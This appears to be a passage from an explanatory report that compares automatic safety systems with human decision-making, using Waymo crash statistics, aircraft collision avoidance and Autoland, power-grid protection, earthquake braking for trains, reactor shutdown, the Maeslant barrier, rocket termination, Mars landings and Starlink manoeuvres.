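| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| 50 million, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
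| 50 million, 2021–2024 | Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |

The counts in the first three rows come from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and their intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact. The differences are too large to be due to chance, so the disagreement is about the human rate.

Estimates of the injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco vary widely. Waymo compares its cars there with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. Part of the gap is due to Waymo's adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, Waymo's figure would be about 4.6. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Waymo weights the human rate towards the dense districts where its taxis do most of their driving, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole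 urban area, including quieter suburbs.

Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since a taxi that works downtown should be compared with a downtown benchmark, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk. The least favourable comparison is between Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that a private driver might never report, and the unadjusted benchmark of 1.27. Waymo's rate is still lower in that comparison, but by 47% rather than the 90% on its page. The size of the reduction is therefore much less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

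The IIHS result depends on a different judgement. Its researchers read the companies' accounts of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly rejected 139 of the other 308. Police had some involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers rejected across all companies, including Waymo. If 16% of Waymo's rejected incidents were added to its count, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

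The companies write those accounts themselves, which may matter more. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model sort the same kind of reports by crash type and by which vehicle hit the other. Contact points, recorded separately in the data, identified 26 crashes in which the automated car hit the other vehicle. The model, relying on the company's wording, agreed in only 7 of them. Human readers could be misled by the same text, though they may be harder to mislead.

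Empty cars lower the injury figures because a robotaxi driving to pick up a customer has no occupants who could be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty cars. People suffered injuries, or may have, in 6 of those and in 15 of the other 33. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had injured people as often as those of occupied cars, there would have been about 29 crashes with actual or possible injuries instead of 21, and the reduction in such crashes would have been 66% instead of 75%. Jang, who counted crashes for all US operators, attributes about 42% of the difference in severity between their crashes and those of human drivers to empty cars.

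A harder objection is that the human average is a low standard, because it includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept it as a measure of how people really drive, but say that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard far too low. Hardly any data exist on miles driven by sober, attentive people, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. A comparison with newer cars is a partial substitute, since many have automatic brakes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest models.

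There have been too few fatal crashes to establish whether Waymo's cars are involved in them less often than human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, cars would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes two involving Waymo before July 2026, a pile-up in San Francisco and a crash that killed a motorcyclist in Arizona, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. If those were the only ones, a count that low would still occur by chance about one time in sixteen at the human rate.

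#### How much is due to fast reactions

A machine can have a low crash rate without being good at emergencies. A driverless car never drinks or texts, and in Waymo's figures the largest reductions are in types of crashes that ordinary careful driving also helps prevent. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human rate, and single-vehicle crashes were 97% below. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below, partly because Waymo cannot control the driver behind.

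Rear-end crashes give a rough idea of how much braking contributes to the safety of automatic cars. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a human-driven car hits the one ahead. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate for such crashes was 91% lower than the human rate, although that figure rests on two crashes and the true reduction could be anywhere from 63% to 98%. Fast braking might therefore prevent about half of the human crashes of this type, and constant attention and longer following distances might prevent much of the rest. This split is approximate because some of the human drivers in the comparison already had automatic brakes.

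The same data are somewhat reassuring about abrupt stops. If driverless cars often braked for no reason, other drivers should run into them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into driverless cars 40% less often than into cars driven by people, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. The data are compatible with a small increase, but not a large one.

#### Operators that publish no mileage

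Other companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, and that Waymo supports better reporting. Teoh and colleagues judged 50 of Cruise's crashes and 10 of Zoox's serious enough to report to the police, but without the mileage, nobody can tell from those totals which company was safer. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

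Jang's study avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. It compares 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, drawn from all the operators that report to NHTSA, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two counts are equal by definition. Without Waymo, the dominant operator, the ratio was one to seven, so the pattern may not be Waymo's alone, but the few remaining crashes are compatible with anything up to nearly one in two. A company's cars could have this favourable mix and still crash more often than human drivers do.

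The Waymo results may not apply elsewhere. The 2021–2024 data include no freeway driving, and Waymo's cities have had little snow. Other companies set different operating limits. In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk told people who wanted later hours that the company was still working on detecting pets in the dark.

Crash data also leave out some kinds of harm. Streetsblog USA lists cases of driverless taxis blocking emergency vehicles, parking in bike lanes and illegally passing school buses. It also cites a finding that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The extra traffic exposes other people to risk even when each mile is safer.

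### What the remote staff do

Driverless taxis have remote staff who can help them, but who cannot brake in time in an emergency. When a Waymo car meets something it cannot interpret, such as a confusing road closure, it can request help from a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still controls the steering and braking, and it can reject the advice. This is called *remote assistance*, as distinct from *remote driving*, in which a person far away works the controls.

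The Santa Monica collision shows why remote assistants cannot handle sudden hazards. If a person took 1.5 seconds to respond and the link added 0.3 seconds, a car at 17 mph would travel nearly 14 metres before the brakes began to work. The taxi had to respond to the child by itself, and the assistant in Michigan could help only afterwards.

Remote assistance suits problems in which a delay does little harm. A taxi can wait at a closed road for a minute while someone decides what it should do, though it may annoy the drivers behind it or block an ambulance. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same car might operate at level 4 or 5 while it waits for advice about a detour and at level 7 or above when it brakes.

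Public records do not show how often remote drivers and assistants affect a crash. NHTSA's database uses a single category for both roles, and companies have filled it in differently. According to Jang, Waymo entered "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the crashes marked "none" would get 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Teoh and colleagues ask for separate categories, and for a record of who or what was driving just before impact.

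### Fighters that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness in seconds because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. A working aircraft may then dive into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, and estimates that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of those. That would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

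Auto GCAS continuously calculates an escape manoeuvre. It finds the aircraft's position on a stored map of the terrain, then predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about 5 g. The system intervenes only when the margin between that path and the ground is about to disappear. It then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

The height at which it must act depends on speed, dive angle and how hard the aircraft can pull. If the speed *v* stays constant, the dive angle is *γ* and the pull is *n* times gravity *g*, the height lost in the pull-up is roughly

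*h* = *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / *g*(*n* − 1)

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 300 metres in a 5 g pull-up. Before the pull-up begins, it descends about 140 metres each second. Triggering the pull-up one second early would therefore prevent pilots from diving below about 440 metres plus the safety margin, instead of 300 metres plus the margin.

That second matters because fighter pilots dive low on purpose. Air Combat Command's design rules say that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A pilot who finds the aircraft pulling away from a target will stop trusting the system or turn it off. The designers therefore made it activate as late as it can while still preventing a crash, and the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes. The system can wait this long with little added risk because the pilot's last way out of a dive is the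 same pull-up that the system would perform. An emergency brake on a fast road can't always wait for the driver's last chance to avoid an obstacle, because by then it may be too late to brake.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also counts 12 F-16s and adds three single-seat F-22s, bringing the published total to 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. The Air Force took years to disclose how the system saved one of those F-22s in 2020, and it may not have announced every save.

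The evidence that an automatic system saved a particular pilot can be very strong. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over the same Nevada range about six months apart, and in one case the system took over at about 2,600 feet. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes an allied trainee who also lost consciousness. An unconscious pilot cannot pull up, and a dive does not correct itself as some heart rhythms do. It is harder to tell whether the system saved a pilot who was awake but distracted, since a warning or a glance outside might have been enough.

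A list of saves does not show how often the system fails. The 98% is an estimate of what the system can do. Checking it would require knowing how many F-16s hit the ground with the system working, and how many hours were flown before and after its introduction in 2014. Even so, saving 12 aircraft is a large benefit for what the research laboratory describes as a software update. The Air Force has since put the system on the F-35 and is developing versions that also avoid other aircraft.

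### Collision advice that pilots fly themselves

On most airliners, the collision avoidance system TCAS leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, usually advising them 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

Pilots have time for this because the manoeuvre is gentle. A typical instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who begins within the expected five seconds of a 25-second warning gains about 500 feet of separation, and one who takes ten seconds still gains about 375. The diving jet would descend 700 metres during the same five-second delay.

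With the collision avoidance system TCAS, the danger is more that pilots will disobey an instruction than that they will respond slowly. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend, while the other went against its own TCAS and followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided and 71 people died. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Pilots are still involved, but the rules leave them almost nothing to decide, and some Airbus aircraft let the autopilot fly the instruction.

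Automating the avoidance manoeuvre in all aircraft would remove delay and disobedience by pilots, but it would also make any false instruction take effect immediately, when people may be standing in the cabin. Trained pilots who have 15 seconds or more to respond lose little by flying the manoeuvre themselves, and they can still refuse an instruction that would fly them into a mountain.

### The first emergency landing by machine

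An aircraft has no safe state in mid-air, so Garmin's Autoland is designed to land it if the pilot cannot fly. The system takes control, chooses an airport, reports its actions to air traffic control and lands the aircraft. King Air Magazine reports that US regulators first certified Autoland in 2020 and that more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver.

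According to Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, a King Air's cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and Garmin's Autoland system activated by itself. Both pilots on board were conscious. After some initial confusion, they chose to monitor the system instead of switching it off, because the flying conditions were complex. Early reports wrongly described a rescue of an incapacitated pilot. AVweb has added a correction to its article but kept the headline, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*.

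By the definitions in the theory section, the system correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated. Loss of pressure is a sensible trigger because thin air can make a crew unconscious, but it does not show whether they are. The mistake did no harm because the pilots could have taken back control. They probably could have landed the aircraft as well. Thurber (2025) reports that the King Air flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for people to breathe.

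The landing therefore shows that the equipment can work outside a test, but not that it saved anyone. A single success is also statistically compatible with almost any success rate above 5%. Confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from certification and test flights until it has been used in more emergencies.

The Royal Australian Air Force concludes that automation can preserve people's room to decide "when seconds matter". In this case, people had more than seconds. A person without oxygen at 23,000 feet typically has several minutes of useful consciousness, and the flight to the runway took longer still. Autoland exists because a pilot may be unable to act at all, and even an hour would not help an untrained passenger.

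## The record of automatic infrastructure and spacecraft

The King Air's pilots could have switched Autoland off, but a relay disconnects a faulty power line within a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. Power grids, railways, reactors and spacecraft have relied on such automatic systems for decades, and some of their records are precise to the millisecond.

| System | Trigger | Time available | Automatic action | What people still do |
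|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power line protection | Current and voltage typical of a short circuit | About 0.1 second | Opens circuit breakers | Choose the settings, repair damage |
| Disconnection of customers | Grid frequency below a limit | Seconds | Cuts off preselected areas | Choose the areas beforehand, order reconnection |
| Earthquake braking | First waves, or strong shaking near the source | None to about 50 seconds | Slows or stops trains | Inspect the track, restart |
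| Reactor shutdown | Readings beyond limits on two or more channels | Seconds | Inserts control rods | Keep the fuel cool |
| Maeslant flood barrier | Forecast water level | Hours | Closes the waterway to Rotterdam | Maintain it, repair faults |
| Rocket flight termination | Flight path outside set limits | Seconds | Breaks up the rocket | Set the limits before launch |
| Mars landing | Speed, altitude and elapsed time | About 7 minutes | Releases parachute, fires engines | Choose the site, write the software |
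| Satellite collision avoidance | Probability of collision above a limit | Hours to days | Changes the orbit slightly | Set the limit, deal with other operators |

The barrier and the satellites usually leave enough time for a person to decide, so their owners had other reasons to automate them.

### Keeping a power grid running

When lightning strikes a power line, current can jump from the wire to the ground and keep flowing through the hot gas. Protective relays at each end of the line detect this short circuit by the surge in current and the drop in voltage, and they open the circuit breakers. Once the current stops, the gas cools, and the breakers can close again after a pause.

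A grid must also match generation to demand at every moment. If a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the missing energy from their own rotation and slow down, which lowers the grid's frequency from its normal 50 Hz (60 Hz in North America). At first,

rate of fall = 50 × *P* ÷ 2*E*

where *P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a grid loses 1,131 MW while its machines store 226,000 megajoules, the frequency falls by 0.125 Hz a second. Unchecked, it would reach 48.8 Hz in less than ten seconds. Power stations disconnect themselves if the frequency falls too far, which makes the shortage worse. Operators therefore hold reserves that respond automatically, and if those run out, relays disconnect customers.

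All of these defences acted in Great Britain on 9 August 2019, after lightning hit a line north of London. The timeline comes from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, which balanced the grid at the time.

| Time after the strike | Event | What or who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | Breakers open at both ends of the line and clear the fault | Relays |
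| 0.2–0.3 seconds | Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output by 737 MW | Turbine controllers |
| About 1 second | A steam turbine at Little Barford power station stops (244 MW), and small generators disconnect (about 500 MW) | Their own protection |
| 25 seconds | Reserves, including batteries, halt the fall at 49.1 Hz | Automatic controls |
| From about 30 seconds | The control room calls up 400 MW of standby generation | People |
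| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford stops (210 MW) | Its own protection |
| 76 seconds | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, and 931 MW of demand loses power | Low-frequency relays |
| 1 minute 47 seconds | The control room begins ordering generation to restore the frequency | People |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | Both |

After the gas turbine stopped, the frequency took 18 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz. In that time a person would have had to notice the loss, realise that no reserves were left and choose about a million customers to cut off. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) notes that the automatic disconnection scheme had not operated for eleven years. It cut 3.2% of demand instead of the intended 5%, but that was enough. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that the scheme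 saved the grid from complete collapse.

People at the local network companies had decided years earlier which areas would lose power first, including one that contained Newcastle airport. People also controlled the recovery, since the companies are not allowed to reconnect anyone until the grid operator tells them to. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

Other automatic devices protected their own equipment but made the emergency worse. The losses at Hornsea and the steam turbine came to 981 MW, just within the 1,000 MW that the operator was prepared to lose. The small generators pushed the total over that limit by switching off. Their protection is meant to switch them off when a fault separates them from the main grid, but they were still connected, so these were false activations. About 150 MW switched off in response to the lightning strike, as the operator expected, and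 about 350 MW in response to the falling frequency. Some 60 trains also shut themselves down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a technician to restart.

Batteries supplied 472 MW of the reserves, and the fastest had contracts to deliver full power within one second. They helped to halt the first fall in frequency, but the frequency still fell far enough to cut off 1.1 million customers, so *Batteries and the blackout* (Energy-Storage.news) is too generous in crediting storage with saving the grid. Such speed becomes more valuable as power stations with heavy spinning machines close, because the frequency falls twice as fast if *E* halves.

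Disconnecting customers protects a power grid only when the problem is too little generation. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 began with high voltage, and automatically disconnecting customers did not prevent collapse.

### Braking before the ground shakes

An earthquake sends out mostly harmless P-waves at about 6 km per second and more destructive S-waves at about 3.5 km per second. Sensors near the source detect the P-waves, and a radio or data link carries the warning ahead of the S-waves. If the system issues an alert *t* seconds after the earthquake starts, a place *D* kilometres away has about *D*/3.5 − *t* seconds before the strong shaking. If *t* is six seconds, a town 100 km away gets about 23 seconds of warning, and one within 21 km gets none.

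The places that get the most warning therefore tend to need it least. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, triggered alerts to more than a million people, some as far away as Modesto, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). Modesto is roughly 275 km from Willits, so a prompt alert would have given people there over a minute to prepare for shaking that many might not notice.

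Trains can use a few seconds of earthquake warning because they start to slow without anyone reading a message. *Earthquake Safety*, from the San Francisco Bay Area rail operator BART, says that BART trains automatically slow to 27 mph, which takes about 20 seconds from 70 mph. BART expects up to 50 seconds of warning for distant earthquakes and none for those within its own region, where automatic braking still saves the driver's reaction time. Metrolink, a commuter railway in southern California, began by sending messages to train crews in 2021 and then tested automatic braking, according to METRO Magazine.

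Japan has much longer experience. According to the magazine Nipponia, the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, introduced a system in 1992 that sent a stop signal three seconds after detecting an earthquake's P-wave. A 2004 replacement cut that to two seconds. It was also meant to reduce false activations, since the older system sometimes stopped trains for very small tremors.

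#### The earthquake of March 2011

The magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake tested a similar system on the line north of Tokyo. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2013), the system cuts power to the line if P-waves suggest a damaging earthquake or if a sensor measures strong shaking. Trains brake automatically when they lose power.

A sensor on the coast detected the P-waves, but the faster trigger failed because the system's estimate of the earthquake was too low to cut the power. About 24 seconds after the first waves, the same sensor measured shaking above the limit of 120 cm/s², and the slower trigger cut the power. Ten trains were then running between stations in the worst-shaken section, several at about 270 km/h, and all stopped without derailing. Government of Japan (2013) reports that trains had slowed from about 270 to 100 km/h before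 the strongest shaking.

A test train derailed as it entered Sendai station. It was travelling at 72 km/h when it lost power, less than two seconds before the main shock arrived. It had slowed to about 14 km/h when two axles left the rails. Nobody was hurt. The Japan Transport Safety Board attributes the limited damage to this low speed and to a guide that kept the derailed car close to the track.

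That train lost 57 km/h in 15 seconds. Braking at the same rate, a train at 270 km/h would need 70 seconds to stop, far longer than most warnings. But 15 seconds of braking would remove 38% of its kinetic energy, which depends on the square of speed, so early braking makes a derailment less violent even when it cannot prevent one.

The system probably underestimated the earthquake because the fault was still rupturing. The rupture eventually covered an area about 400 km long and 200 km wide, and the first seconds of shaking could not show how far it would spread. Google's warning system, which uses the motion sensors in phones, also underestimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey in February 2023. The BBC reported that the system's first estimate was below 5 and that it sent its most urgent alert to only 469 people, though about 10 million were close enough to need it.

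One remedy is to add an independent source of warnings. Japan's national weather agency issued its public alert 14 seconds before the railway cut the power, and a maintenance worker on the test train received it on a mobile phone in time to brace. The railway later connected its system to the agency's warnings.

Braking has not ended derailments. In March 2022, 16 of a bullet train's 17 cars came off the track after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake. The Japan Times (2022) reported no injuries among the 78 people on board, and the railway credited safety measures it had added after an earlier derailment. According to The Nation's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake’s 2nd jolt*, the train left the rails just before or after it stopped. Braking had removed almost all its speed by then, but even a stationary train can derail on a shaking viaduct.

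#### An earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025, phones across northern California sounded an alarm for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never occurred. The US Geological Survey's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to readings from five stations. Three sent false data because of one communications problem near Reno, a fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth picked up city noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

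A common-cause failure supplied three of the five readings, so only two more stations had to be wrong to produce a false alert. Requiring several stations to agree should prevent false alerts when the stations fail independently, since five separate faults at the same moment would be extraordinarily unlikely.

The alarm also reached the Bay Area, over 200 miles away, where a real earthquake of that size would probably not have been felt, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). In a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress asked the agency how it decides whether to send an alert. In March 2026, the detection system reported several more non-existent earthquakes, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, but no phone alarms sounded. SFist also recalls a 2023 drill in which a time-zone mistake sent the alert at 3:19 a.m.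 instead of 10:19, waking people up.

*California's earthquake warning system notified over one million people*, from the California Governor's Office, reports 6.8 million alerts for 194 earthquakes through the state's MyShake app, but not how many arrived before the shaking. Without that figure, or the number of damaging earthquakes the app missed, the total shows how widely people use the system but little about how well it works. Automatic alerts are easier to justify for trains, because a false alert slows passengers down for a few minutes, while false alarms on phones, like those in cars, reduce people's trust.

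### Voting in a nuclear reactor

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements such as power, coolant pressure or flow pass set limits. In a common design, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. The system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction in a few seconds. A power cut also releases the rods, so the system does not need electricity to shut the reactor down.

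Engineers install several independent channels for each measurement and typically require two out of four to agree. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm.

| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 |
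| Any two of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |

Acting on a signal from any one channel almost eliminates missed activations but quadruples needless shutdowns. Requiring signals from two channels makes both errors rare, and technicians can test one channel while the others keep monitoring.

These figures assume that channels fail independently. If one failure in 20 affects all four channels at once, the chance of missing a real danger rises to about 5 in 10,000, more than a hundred times higher. Adding more channels of the same type would barely reduce that chance.

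In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey detected a problem and ordered a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stuck. Both had been poorly maintained. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. A similar failure three days earlier had gone unnoticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment as the automatic command. US regulators then required plants to have a more diverse means of shutting down. The operators were a useful backup because they used a different mechanism and the fault happened at low power, which gave them time to act.

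Disagreement between sensors can also shut a system down. In August 2019, the steam turbine at Little Barford stopped because its three speed signals did not match. Stopping in that case is a cautious way to protect a turbine, but the grid needed this one to keep running.

A reactor also needs people and equipment to keep it safe long after the control rods drop. Immediately after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6% of its full heat, and operators must keep removing heat for days under the timing rules for human action described earlier. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically in the same earthquake that stopped the bullet trains. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and all three melted down.

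### A flood barrier under computer control

The Maeslant barrier, which opened in 1997, has two floating gates, each about 210 metres long, that can close off the waterway between Rotterdam and the North Sea. A computer uses weather and water forecasts to decide when to close the barrier, usually when the water at Rotterdam is forecast to reach three metres above the Dutch reference level. The computer warns shipping, floats the gates into the channel and sinks them, and later refloats them.

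A storm gives hours of notice, so people would have time to decide whether to close the barrier. The designers gave the decision to a computer because they expected a person to make mistakes too often during a rare, stressful night. They also worried that an official could wait too long, since closing the barrier blocks one of the world's busiest ports and the official might be blamed for a needless closure. The gates must also reopen in time, because the Rhine keeps flowing towards the sea and can flood the land behind them.

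The barrier's designers had aimed for at most one failure in 1,000 closures, but when Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch water authority, reassessed it in the mid-2000s, the estimate was closer to one in 10. Changes to equipment, software and maintenance improved that to about one in 100. Rijkswaterstaat also stationed trained staff at the barrier during storms to repair faults. The original comparison between a fallible person and a dependable computer had left out the pumps, motors, valves and communications that must also work for the barrier to close.

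Experience alone could not have revealed the difference, because the barrier closes for a test only about once a year and very rarely for a storm. It first closed at its normal threshold in December 2023, 26 years after it opened. Even 30 closures in a row without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 9%. Engineers therefore have to estimate the barrier's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, although this method had already produced an estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 100.

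### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

A rocket that leaves its planned path may threaten a populated area within seconds. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track and could send a command to destroy it. On many newer rockets, an onboard computer does this. It works out the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares them with limits that safety staff loaded before launch, and fires explosive charges if the rocket exceeds a limit. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

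Automating flight termination removes the need for a radio link to the ground as well as the delay of a safety officer's reaction. In May 2017, officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket after they lost its tracking data. The rocket was flying correctly, but a contractor had misconfigured equipment on the ground. The officials followed their rules, and an onboard system would not have needed the faulty link.

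SpaceX's first full Starship test, on 20 April 2023, revealed a different weakness, in the explosive charges meant to destroy a failing rocket. The rocket lost engines, then control, and began to tumble. The automatic system correctly ordered its destruction and the charges fired, but they were too weak to break up the tanks promptly. The rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 more seconds, far longer than intended. An object moving at 300 metres a second travels 12 km in that time. SpaceX strengthened the system and retested it before the next flight.

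Even when the system works perfectly, destroying the rocket is safe only because planners choose a flight path where debris may fall only in areas kept clear of people.

### Landing on Mars

When NASA's Perseverance rover reached Mars in February 2021, its radio signals took over 11 minutes to reach Earth, while the descent took about seven. The first sign that it had entered the atmosphere arrived about four minutes after it had landed, so engineers could not intervene in the descent. The onboard computer opened the parachute, dropped the heat shield, compared camera images with a stored map to pick a safe spot, and fired the engines.

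NASA landed nine of ten spacecraft on Mars between 1976 and 2021, not counting two small probes designed to hit the surface at speed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The missions also differed greatly, so the record of one design is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

Two failures show how a simple trigger can be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, and investigators concluded that its software had probably registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as contact with the ground and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. In 2016, a motion sensor on Europe's Schiaparelli lander gave its maximum reading for about a second, which made the computer's estimate of the craft's orientation wrong. The radar was working, but the software combined its measurements with the wrong orientation and calculated that the craft was below the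 surface of Mars. It then released the parachute and soon stopped the engines, while the craft was still about 3.7 km up. A check that rejected impossible altitudes might have saved the lander.

### An avoidance manoeuvre every 76 seconds

Satellites in low orbit pass other satellites and debris at several kilometres a second, but operators often know about a close approach days in advance. Many organisations have analysts on call around the clock to decide whether to move a satellite, according to *Collision avoidance*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). SpaceX automates that decision for Starlink, its network of internet satellites. According to a filing quoted by Tesmanian, the satellites assess the risk and plan manoeuvres "without human input", under human oversight.

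SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. This was 43% more than DLR's figure of 144,404 for the equivalent half-year in 2024–2025. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the total for the latest year at more than 355,000.

Nearly all of these manoeuvres avoided objects that would have missed anyway. A Starlink satellite moves when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual industry limit is 1 in 10,000. If the risk had been exactly at SpaceX's limit each time, the 207,152 manoeuvres would have prevented an expected 0.06 collisions in total. The true figure could be higher, because some risks were well above the limit. By the reasoning in the theory section, SpaceX treats a collision as at least 3 million times worse than a needless manoeuvre. This is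 plausible, because a manoeuvre uses a little propellant, while a collision can scatter debris that endangers other satellites for years.

People could in principle approve each manoeuvre, which at ten minutes each would take about eight analysts working around the clock. But they would spend all day approving responses to tiny risks, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that approval would soon become a formality. SpaceX instead uses people where the rule is not enough. Its staff coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the half-year. They also plan trajectories weeks ahead to keep satellites well away from crewed space stations, according to SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations*.

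Two satellites that both move to avoid a collision could steer into each other, so their operators need to coordinate. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the usual agreement gives that operator the first chance to move, then makes SpaceX responsible closer to the encounter. NASA tested a different arrangement. One of its small Starling satellites accepted responsibility for moving through SpaceX's screening service, then planned and flew a manoeuvre by itself to avoid a Starlink satellite.

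SpaceX listed 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites that nobody had yet tracked well | 5 |
| Outage of the US website that distributes collision warnings | 3 |
| Poor or missing position data from another operator | 2 |

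The 22 cases came from late, missing or inaccurate data, and according to SpaceX, none involved a wrong decision aboard a Starlink satellite. More capable onboard software could not easily correct such data. The three cases caused by the website had the same origin, and a longer outage could affect thousands of satellites at once.

### What separates them from learned systems

Most of these machines choose among very few actions. A relay opens a breaker or leaves it closed, and a reactor's protection system drops the rods or leaves them up. Engineers can study the consequences of each action, including when the machine takes it by mistake. A driverless car has to choose among many possible paths on a street its designers have never seen. Perseverance and the Starlink satellites also choose among many paths, but their surroundings are simpler, and engineers can describe most of what matters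 with equations.

Operators can also test the triggers. BART does this during California's annual earthquake drill. In October 2025, staff set off the warning to check that trains would slow to 27 mph, according to BART's *October 16* (2025). Operators close the Maeslant barrier every year for the same reason. Such tests find stuck breakers and broken links, but they rarely reproduce the conditions of a real emergency. Hornsea's turbines had the manufacturer's standard settings, yet they shut down when a brief voltage dip set off an electrical oscillation while some of the wind farm's equipment was out of service. Fixed rules can therefore have unexpected results too, especially when many controllers affect one another.

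Trains and power lines, like chemical plants, have a known safe state. A train can be stopped or a line disconnected, and it can stay that way while people find out what happened. For the other systems, safety depends on more than stopping or disconnecting. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, the customers who lose power may include a hospital, and a Mars lander cannot stop during its descent.

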